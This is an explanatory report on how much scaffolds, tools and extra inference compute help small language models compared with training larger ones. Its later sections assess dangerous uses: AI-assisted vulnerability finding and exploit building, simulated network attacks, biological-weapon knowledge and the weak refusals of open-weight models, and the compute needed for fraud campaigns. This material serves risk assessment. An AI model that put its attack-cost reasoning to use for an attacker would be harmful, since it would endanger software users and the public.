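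The results depended heavily on the task. Teams with a coordinator raised average success on financial analysis by 81%, because separate agents could research revenue, costs and the market at the same time. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

Across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, Kim and colleagues found that the gains from extra agents fade once a single agent already succeeds about 45% of the time. The figure comes from a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

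0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero when b is 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. Above that, a team has fewer mistakes to correct but still has to spend tokens on coordination.

The 45% figure is very imprecise, and it is safer to treat the finding as a tendency than as a rule. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also points out that the high and low success rates come from different benchmarks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of ability from that of the task. On Terminal-Bench, teams with a coordinator did 19% worse than single agents, even though single agents averaged only 34%.

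Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service with six models, including versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They compared a single agent with a team made up of a coordinator, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. The team did worse in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

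The coordinator never saw the tool descriptions, which was a serious flaw in the team's design. When told to change records, the database agent failed to follow the order exactly as written about three quarters of the time. Because of the design flaw, the result is weak evidence against teams in general, but it shows how much can go wrong when one agent plans and another acts. McClendon and colleagues' scaffold avoids most of this problem by having the main agent both plan and use the tools.

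### Small models with tools against large ones

The most impressive results for small models with tools mostly involve extra training. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-8B to pick the right tools from a large collection. Ornith (2026), a model developer, trained its Ornith-1.5 models on tasks and scaffolds that the models generated themselves. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's small orchestrator was trained to direct other models and tools. The table compares these results with two that involved no extra training.

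| Small system | Large model | Result | Extra training | Large model's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75B model in Mingbird (Wang and Huang) | 4.7B model in OpenCode | 66.4 against 63.2 | No | Different scaffold; 96.8 in Mingbird |
| Qwen3.5-9B, any of 32 attempts (Suvarna and colleagues) | GLM-5.2, one attempt | 85.0% against 72.8% | No | Same scaffold; 92.0% with 32 attempts |
| Qwen3-8B (Zhou and colleagues) | Llama-4-Maverick, 402B | Small model better at choosing tools | Yes | No equivalent training |
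| Ornith-1.5-9B (Ornith) | Gemma 4 31B | 47.0 against 43.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Yes | Not stated |
| 8B orchestrator (*ToolOrchestra*) | GPT-5 at every step | Small model's system better at customer service | Yes | GPT-5 is also part of the small model's system |

In the two cases without extra training, the larger model leads again when it has the same scaffold and number of attempts. The result for Qwen3.5-9B also depends on using the benchmark's own tests to identify a successful attempt. When the model had to choose among its 32 attempts itself, it scored 54.2%. Training can widen the gap too. Ornith's largest model, with 397 billion parameters, scored 86.1 on the test used for its 9-billion-parameter model.

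*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates what training adds from what the scaffold adds. Gemma 4 12B, acting as a customer-service agent, reviewed its failed conversations and wrote new rules for itself. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train it to work with those rules. After two rounds, its success rate had risen by 12.5 points in retail and 19.5 in airline service, which closed most of the gap to three leading large models.

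On airline tasks that the original agent had never solved, the rules alone succeeded 27% of the time and training alone 5%. On tasks it had always solved, the trained model succeeded 95% to 99% of the time, compared with 87% to 93% for the rules. The scaffold's rules mainly supplied missing knowledge, while training made the model more consistent. Consistency matters more over repeated work, because a system that handles 90% of conversations correctly gets four in a row right 66% of the time, while one that handles 97% correctly does so 89% of the time.

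Training matters for orchestrators because they have to judge when a task is too hard for a cheap model. NVIDIA's orchestrator called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps. In *E³-Orch* (2026), another orchestrator learned to make this judgement. During training, the share of calls handled by the weaker of its two models rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics problems but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Without such training, small models judge poorly when they need help. When Suvarna and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to predict its chances of success before starting each task, its average prediction was 38 points too high.

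## How much training compute a scaffold is worth

The gains described so far are in different units, such as points on contest programming, tasks finished in simulated apps and questions answered about geography. Even ten points on one benchmark can be much harder to get than ten points on another. Converting each gain into training compute puts them all on the scale that compute thresholds use. The conversion is only rough, because it depends heavily on the task and on how much inference compute the scaffold uses.

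### Reading a gain off a curve

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a bare model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute that also uses the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a bare model would need to reach the higher score.
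4. Divide C′ by C.

The models should belong to one family, and their developer should have used the training compute efficiently. Otherwise the ratio partly measures wasteful training.

Step 3 requires a curve of score against training compute. Over a limited range, scores often rise by about the same number of points, m, for every tenfold increase in compute. If a technique adds g points, then

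compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/m)

In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, a better way of training a verifier added 8 points on mathematics problems. A model with 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher. The 8 points are therefore worth about 8 times the training compute (200^(8/20)).

The amount of training compute a scaffold is worth depends heavily on how quickly bare models' scores rise with compute. The GVS5H scaffold added 25.6 points to Qwen3.8-27B's score on contest programming. If bare models gain 30 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the scaffold was worth a 7-fold increase. At 20 points the factor is 19, and at 10 points it is over 360. Gao and colleagues did not measure how bare models' scores rise with compute, so their result doesn't establish which factor is right.

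When there are too few models to draw a curve, comparing two models can give a lower bound on the gain from a scaffold. If a small model with a scaffold outscores a larger model from the same family without one, the gain is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. Many of the gains Davidson and colleagues report are lower bounds like this.

### The first estimates

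They surveyed results from other papers and found that most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. These are the estimates closest to scaffolding:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | about the same |
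| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on several benchmarks | up to 10 times |
| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on school mathematics | 200 times |
| An agent that searches, tests and reflects (LATS) | over 10 on simple programming | about 80 times |
| A thousand times as many samples (AlphaCode) | over 100 on contest programming | 1,000 times |

Toolformer and the verifier also needed extra training, which took 0.1% or less of the original training compute. The LATS figure is based on GPT-3.5 outscoring GPT-4 when only GPT-3.5 used the agent. This estimate is uncertain because OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues relied on outside estimates.

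Some of these estimates now look too high. The one for step-by-step reasoning came from Google's PaLM models. The largest of these had too little training for its size, which made it easy to beat. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different family of models, they got factors of only 1.2 to 2 on seven benchmarks. On an eighth, the larger bare model did worse than the smaller one, which made the calculation meaningless. The newer tests also involved less mathematics, which probably explains part of the drop.

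Developers have since trained models to reason at length without a scaffold. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's older models and uses it to convert the scores of o1, the company's first reasoning model, into equivalent training compute. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was worth about nine times the training compute. Estimates for other models and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. In Anthropic's Claude models, roughly half the gain came from the reasoning training and half from letting the model reason for longer.

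A current model therefore probably already has some of the abilities that a scaffold added in 2023. The GVS5H results also suggest this, since the scaffold helped Kimi-K3 only when reasoning was switched off.

### Exchanging training for inference

The compute-equivalent gain leaves out the price of running the technique. Villalobos and Atkinson included it in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), which estimates how much more inference compute a model needs to make up for less training:

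| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that split into steps or easier parts | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap, reliable checking | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

The last row is the least certain, because it comes from programming and formal proofs, where Villalobos and Atkinson had to extend their curve to twice the range of the data. When a contestant could submit only ten programs, and so had to choose among its samples, extra inference could reduce training compute by at most a factor of 10, which took about 28 times as much inference compute.

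The limits are easiest to see on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis. A line joining all the combinations that give the same score is shaped roughly like an L. A scaffold is a good substitute for training only near the bend, where a developer can use less of one kind of compute and make up for it with more of the other. At one end, the line is nearly vertical, because no amount of inference makes up for less training. At the other end, it is nearly flat, because more training hardly reduces the inference a task needs.

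Combining techniques can widen the useful range, but Villalobos and Atkinson expect most combinations to cut training compute by no more than a factor of 100 to 1,000. Techniques that work in the same way, such as two methods of sampling many answers, mostly duplicate each other. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar rate, with ten times the inference compute worth about three to ten times the training compute, but it relies partly on Villalobos and Atkinson's study.

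#### Equal total compute

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared two models on competition mathematics. A small Google model received extra inference compute, while a model about 14 times larger answered once. Both used the same total compute for training and inference combined.

Suppose the larger model has M times the parameters and both models train on the same text. The larger model then costs M times as much to train and M times as much per answer. For the totals to match, the small model can multiply its inference compute by

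M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will write over its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. The 3 appears because training takes six operations per parameter for each token and inference takes two. With M = 14, the three values of R that Snell and colleagues used give very different allowances:

| Lifetime use (R) | Inference allowance of the small model |
|---|---|
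| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

With light use, the small model usually did better on easy and medium questions, and sometimes on hard ones. With heavy use, it did better only on easier questions. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, however much was used, and a larger model was a better use of compute.

The small model had advantages in the comparison. Snell and colleagues trained it to revise its answers, and trained a verifier to score its reasoning. The large model had neither and made only one attempt. The researchers also chose the best strategy for each level of difficulty, but did not count the compute needed to find out how hard a question was.

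*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mathematical analysis of a simplified model, reached a similar conclusion a year later. It found that adding compute to inference helps more than adding it to training when the judge is good and the task is easy, and that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

#### Two later corrections

Snell and colleagues counted two operations per parameter for each token. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this count makes small models look too efficient. To write each new token, a model must look back over all the earlier ones, and the chip must fetch stored data about them from memory. Smaller models need less stored data, but the amount shrinks much more slowly than model size. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes of it, almost three times the size of the model, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3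 needs only 8 gigabytes.

With these factors included, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that extra compute was better used on a larger model up to about 14 billion parameters, and beyond that on longer reasoning or more attempts. For another family of models, the crossover was at about 7 billion. The researchers assumed a busy server that handles many requests at once. The tradeoff is different for a single user on a laptop, because the chip has to fetch the whole model for each token and a small model is much quicker to fetch.

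Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that a developer who plans to sample many answers should spend a fixed training budget on a much smaller model, trained on far more text, than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. They fitted their formulas to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters, then confirmed the prediction by training more small models. They counted a question as solved if any sample was right, so the result assumes a perfect verifier. It also leaves out the memory use that Sadhukhan and colleagues measured.

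Developers already train small models this way. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter, a thousand times what the usual rule recommends. Some of the performance that seems to come from a scaffold making up for missing training may therefore come from training the small model did receive.

### A check against recent models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses public test results to check the trade-off between training and inference compute on newer models. The main analysis covers four benchmarks of science, mathematics, general expertise and reasoning over long documents. It groups results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models wrote, then averages the ten best scores in each group.

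Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off for models from every half-year release period. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and could usually use more tokens before their scores levelled off. However, the rate at which extra tokens raised scores showed no consistent trend.

To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both values are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude.

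The difference in operations is smaller still, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If a developer increases parameters and training text in step, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. Fourteen times the tokens would take about 4.6 times the operations. Ruiloba Portilla notes that token counts don't capture this, and the active parameters of many closed models are unknown.

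The analysis has two other weaknesses as a guide to scaffolds. It compares different models, so the ones that write more tokens may also be newer and better trained. It also covers only single runs of each model, mostly with longer or shorter reasoning, and leaves out repeated sampling with a verifier. The levelling off is good evidence that longer reasoning has limits, but a scaffold with a reliable verifier could keep improving beyond that point.

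#### Two models from one family

The open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI released them on the same day, and users can set each to low or high reasoning effort.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 21 billion | 117 billion |
| Active parameters | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.49 × 10²³ | 4.94 × 10²⁴ |

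The larger model, which used nine times the training compute, scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service.

Each of these rates comes from just two points, one at low effort and one at high, so a small error in either score could change the ratio a lot. A ratio can also be large because the smaller model barely improved. The larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks, and that general pattern is more believable than the exact figure.

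The data suggest that inference replaces training least effectively on hard, long tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite. If extra tokens help the larger model more, the smaller one falls further behind as both use more of them. Snell and colleagues' results on the hardest mathematics questions also suggest that this substitution works worst on hard tasks.

### When the small model stops being cheaper

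A developer pays for training once and for inference on every task. A small model with a scaffold saves on the first and usually costs more on the second, so it has the lower total only up to a certain number of tasks:

break-even tasks = training compute saved ÷ extra inference compute per task

The gpt-oss models can serve as an example. Training the smaller one saved 4.94 × 10²⁴ − 5.49 × 10²³, or about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the larger model writes 10,000 tokens per task, and the smaller one in a scaffold does equally well with 14 times as many, the rate from GPQA Diamond. The costs per task are then:

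- **Larger model:** 2 × 5.1 billion × 10,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁴ operations
- **Smaller model with the scaffold:** 2 × 3.6 billion × 140,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁵ operations

The scaffold adds about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per task, so the break-even point is about 4.8 billion tasks. A scaffold that adds more operations per task breaks even after fewer tasks. The last column shows how long a service takes to reach the break-even point if 300 million users each send one request a day, the traffic in an example by Villalobos and Atkinson.

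| Tokens compared with the larger model | Break-even tasks | Time for the mass service |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 105 billion | almost a year |
| 14 times | 4.8 billion | 16 days |
| 100 times | 620 million | 2 days |
| 1,000 times | 61 million | 5 hours |

Someone with a thousand tasks falls far short of these numbers. Even with the heaviest scaffold in the table, those tasks would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one sixty-thousandth of the training compute saved. That person only needs to know whether the scaffold works. Within a day, a mass service would use more compute running the same scaffold than it had saved on training. It would do better to train a larger model or, as Roberts and colleagues suggest, to train a small one for longer.

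This explains why companies may sell the public a cheaper configuration than the one they use themselves. Villalobos and Atkinson expect widely used models to run with little inference compute, while a few customers or the company's own researchers use more to get better results from the same model.

The example assumes that the scaffold closes the gap, which the gpt-oss results make doubtful for tasks like SciCode. It also leaves out memory use, and including it would bring the break-even point closer. Someone who downloads published weights pays for neither training run, so the training saved matters to them only if the larger model is unavailable or won't fit on their hardware.

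A scaffold's design can change the result as much as the choice of model. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that completed the same software task in every scaffold tested, at costs that differed by a factor of 139. The difference can be smaller with larger models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold hardly affected either model's accuracy.

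The cost of a given level of performance also falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on a broad index of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold excluding an early outlier. At either rate, a mass service could in a year or two afford performance that only a user with few tasks can afford now, though it would usually have to switch to a newer model.

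### Why one conversion number misleads

The gain from a single scaffolding technique can range from nothing to a very large factor depending on the task, so adjusting every model's training compute by a fixed multiple, such as ten, would be inaccurate. Toolformer's tools were worth more than 20 times the training compute on arithmetic and nothing on translation, even though one of the tools was a translator. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from reasoning models on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined.

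The value of longer reasoning also depends on the type of question. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares ordinary small models with ones trained to imitate long reasoning. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained with a fifth of the compute matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model. On open-ended questions, the reasoning models came much closer to using inference compute efficiently.

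A very large factor can mean that more training hardly helps, rather than that the technique is powerful. Davidson and colleagues calculated that further training on clean scientific text, combined with majority voting, was worth 1.2 million times the compute on one mathematics benchmark and 6 times on another. They considered some of these estimates implausible and attributed this to the straight line they had fitted. For tasks that need tools, such as running an experiment on laboratory equipment, a model without them scores zero at any size, so the benefit can't be expressed as an amount of training compute.

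The factor also changes with the size of the model. Weaver's verifiers helped a 70-billion-parameter model more than an 8-billion one, while GVS5H mostly helped the models with the lowest starting scores. If a technique works better on larger models, a factor measured on a small model will be too low for large ones. Published factors are also biased upward, because researchers tend to test a technique on benchmarks where it does well.

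Even on a single task, extra training may not replace a scaffold if the model stays the same size. When Gai and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate their scaffold, changing the amount of training data, the mix, the format or the number of training rounds did not close the gap between the model and the scaffold in the settings they tested. One explanation they consider is that reproducing the whole scaffold takes a larger model than carrying out its individual calls.

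## Whether the gains carry over to dangerous tasks

Researchers have measured scaffolding gains mostly on harmless work such as mathematics, programming and customer service. The gains vary so much from task to task that an average over this work is a poor guide to dangerous tasks. A scaffold is more likely to help a small model with a dangerous task that has these features:

- **Cheap checking:** someone can find out quickly and safely whether an attempt worked.
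- **Short steps:** the task divides into parts that the model can do one at a time, and a mistake in one part doesn't ruin the rest.
- **Available knowledge:** the model already knows what the task requires, or a tool can supply it.

| Task | Cheap checking | Short steps | Available knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Partly | Yes, file by file | Yes for common types of flaw |
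| Exploiting flaws and attacking networks | Yes on a test copy, less so on a defended network | No, long chains | Partly |
| Biological weapons | No | Partly | Published facts yes, hands-on skill no |
| Fraud and influence campaigns | Slow and noisy | Yes for single messages | Yes |

### Finding software flaws

A cyberattack usually needs a flaw in software (a vulnerability) and a working way to take advantage of it (an exploit). In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) weighs the public evidence for each skill separately.

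The evidence on exploits is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. After the release, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, so the rise may partly reflect more spending. In curl, which has been heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably fewer false alarms and better ranking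 of flaws. Its skill at exploits helps here, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, and a model that cannot build one lacks this check.

#### Did small models find the same flaws?

The best-known claim for small models comes from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE. Fort gave eight cheaper models code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight, including the small gpt-oss-20b, recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only gpt-oss-120b fully explained a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

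These models recognised the flaws, but they had a lot of help. Fort had already found the function that contained the flaw, gave them only that function, and explained where its input came from. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt even pointed to the kind of arithmetic at fault, as a penetration tester notes in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*.

The models also raised many false alarms. When a reader suggested testing the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original code and in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code. At those rates, a report multiplies the odds that a function is flawed by only 1.5. If one function in a hundred had such a flaw, a report would be right about 1.5% of the time. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time, though this is probably a harsh test, since repaired code still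 looks much like the flawed version.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without that help. Each model got the whole file and a simple request to find the vulnerability. The models named the flaw as the main finding and explained part of how it worked in only two of 40 runs on the FreeBSD file. In another eight, they reached the right function after first reporting something else. Most of the models did much better when they saw only the relevant function.

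A scaffold can do some of this narrowing itself. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a program called nano-analyzer, which processes every file in three stages. One call writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. Another looks for flaws with the briefing in hand. Several rounds of sceptical review, with the ability to search the rest of the code, then discard findings that look wrong. The results for the FreeBSD flaw were much better than those from single calls:

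| Test | What the models saw | Flaw reported in original code | Flaw reported in repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, single calls | One function, with an explanation | 18 of 18 runs | 12 of 18 runs |
| Semgrep | The whole file | 2 of 40 runs | Not tested |
| Fort, nano-analyzer | The whole file, in the scaffold | 13 of 18 runs | 1 of 18 runs |

The tests used different models and standards, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, gpt-oss-20b found the flaw in two of three runs inside the scaffold, while much larger models mostly missed it with Semgrep's simple prompt. Fort had written nano-analyzer's prompts for memory errors, which include this flaw, and already knew the answer. The last column counts only reports of this flaw, so it leaves out any other false alarms about the same file.

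Fort then ran the scaffold on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest closed model in the tests. This is better evidence that a scaffolded small model can find bugs, because nobody knew in advance which bugs were there. Hundreds of reports passed the scaffold's own review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked with the help of coding assistants, and a number of them described real bugs. A maintainer had confirmed at least one, and the security team was investigating a memory error about 26 years old. All the experiments together cost under $100.

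Fort doesn't say what share of those reports were wrong, and the coding assistants did part of the checking, so the results are not due to the small model alone. For Mythos Preview, outside firms confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 candidates they reviewed, or 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. They had not reviewed the other 21,119. Nano-analyzer reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's more complex system had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

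Which model does best also depends on the type of flaw. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, an open-weight model beat Mythos on one type, finding more of the known flaws with fewer false alarms for $4.29 a run. The comparison is imperfect because Semgrep graded Mythos differently and Mythos was searching for many types of flaw at once. AISLE and Semgrep sell security software, which gives them a reason to emphasise the system around the model.

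Small models in a good scaffold can therefore find some real flaws very cheaply. That helps defenders, who can scan their own code, but an attacker may need only one flaw and can ignore the hundreds of reports that don't lead to a usable one.

### Building exploits and attacking networks

Fort asked models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw but did not have them build and test an exploit. Their answers were often plausible, though none reproduced the most inventive step in Mythos Preview's exploit.

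The clearest results on actual exploits come from much larger models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, gives results on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. Even Kimi K3, which is far larger than Qwen3.8-27B, never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A scaffold could help a small model here, since a test copy of the software quickly shows whether an exploit works, but the gain would have to be very large.

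#### How scores rise with the token budget

AISI and the security company Irregular also measured how much large models gain from longer attempts. In their study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

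AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gain as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, made the horizon six or seven times as long. It rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 for the most capable models.

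Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. If small models behave like older ones, a larger budget will raise their scores but leave them further behind large models. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of the two gpt-oss models on scientific programming showed the same pattern, although neither result comes from testing a small model on cyber tasks.

Long attacks are especially demanding. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With 100 million, the leading models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

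Weaker models seem to fall further behind on these long chains than on short tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, but on the simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older on short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models even at its release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, but the results are consistent with small differences in per-step reliability compounding over many steps.

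Low prices can make up for some unreliability by allowing more attempts. At list prices, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the cheaper model for the price of one with Opus. Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate and attempts are independent, ten more attempts would have a 65% chance of producing at least one success.

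Repeated attempts are much less useful against a real organisation that monitors its network, because a failed attempt could alert it. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The simulated attacker also starts with access to the network, which would normally take extra work to get.

### Biological weapons

Many models can answer hard biology questions without any scaffold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares 13 open-weight models on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. Each of the test's 200 questions lists several statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. The models scored between 43% and 59%. Even a score of 33% beats the median expert, who answered questions chosen to match their own field. One of the models was gpt-oss-120b, which uses few parameters per token but has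 a total size well above Puri's limit for small models.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) similarly reports that one of Amazon's lighter models scored within the usual range of leading models on tests of hazardous knowledge. Missing facts may therefore be less of an obstacle for small models than their size suggests, and a search tool could supply some of them.

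Refusals offer limited protection when a model's weights are open. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 52 models on expert-written prompts. The most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in biological ability.

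Answering questions is very different from doing laboratory work. Reflection cautions that the molecular biology test cannot show whether a model could complete an experiment or help someone else do so.

#### What tools add

Tools let models do biological work on a computer, not just answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three such tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent outperformed the median expert on all three. The agents did best where they could rely on published knowledge and well-documented procedures, and less well on a task that needed new reasoning.

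Specialist AI models that predict or design biological molecules are another kind of tool. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) suggests that leading language models can make protein design easier for users by finding and running the right tool. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that agents may increasingly combine several such tools across a whole project.

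These findings mostly concern leading models, so they don't show how much a small model would gain. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) argues that, even for large models, earlier tests don't measure how much biological tools increase dangerous abilities. Many of those tests cover only what a model knows, and others have the model use tools only for side tasks.

#### Why checking is the bottleneck

A programming scaffold can test a candidate solution in seconds. In biology, a real test requires laboratory work, which can take days or weeks and needs equipment, materials and skill. Working with a dangerous organism can also harm the person doing the test. If each test takes a week, a verification loop gets about 50 attempts a year. When an attempt fails, it may not be clear which step went wrong.

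Checks on a computer are faster but less reliable than physical tests. Design software can predict how a molecule will behave, but, as with an incomplete set of software tests, a design can pass and still not work. A scaffold that tries thousands of designs will also find more that the software wrongly rates as good. Asking another model to judge a laboratory plan has a similar weakness, because it may make the same mistakes as the first model.

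AISI's results from other fields support this. Larger token budgets kept improving scores where agents could run code or test an exploit, but on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The comparison is indirect because HealthBench doesn't test laboratory work.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that agents already let experts try far more designs than before, but people still do the physical work. Automated laboratories could ease this bottleneck by doing that work and returning the results directly to a model, which would give the scaffold the feedback it lacks. An expert with a laboratory can supply that feedback now, so a scaffold probably adds more to an expert's abilities than to a novice's.

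### Fraud and influence campaigns

Fraudulent messages and propaganda posts are short and need little specialist knowledge. A small model may write them well enough without a scaffold, so for these tasks its unaided ability matters more than the gain from scaffolding.

Puri argues in a January 2026 study that small models are enough. Puri followed Meta's Llama models over time and found that all the size classes had drifted towards an average score of about 45% on the leaderboard's six benchmarks. The best model of any size scored 52%. Puri concedes that developers may have tuned models to these benchmarks, so similar scores need not mean similar usefulness.

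Puri then simulated the computation needed for four kinds of campaign, each based on a real case: fraudulent emails to a company's staff, a network of automated social media accounts, voice-cloning scams and fake sexual images. The simulations used language models of 2 to 30 billion parameters and varied details such as the number and length of messages. To allow for unknowns, Puri widened the resulting ranges by a factor of ten in both directions. A single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple computer could handle most of each range, and ten of the older chips would cover even the highest estimates.

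One graphics card could easily generate the text for the social media campaign, which consists of 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each. At the upper end, that is 10 million tokens, and a 30-billion-parameter model would use 2 × 30 billion × 10 million, or 6 × 10¹⁷, operations to generate them. Spread over 15 days, that is less than half a trillion operations a second.

#### Could a lower compute limit stop such campaigns?

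Puri also estimates that five ordinary uses of AI each need more computation than any of the campaigns. If so, a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also block normal business and research. The table compares Puri's estimates for these uses with figures for the two text campaigns, calculated from the study's settings using the usual rule for inference compute.

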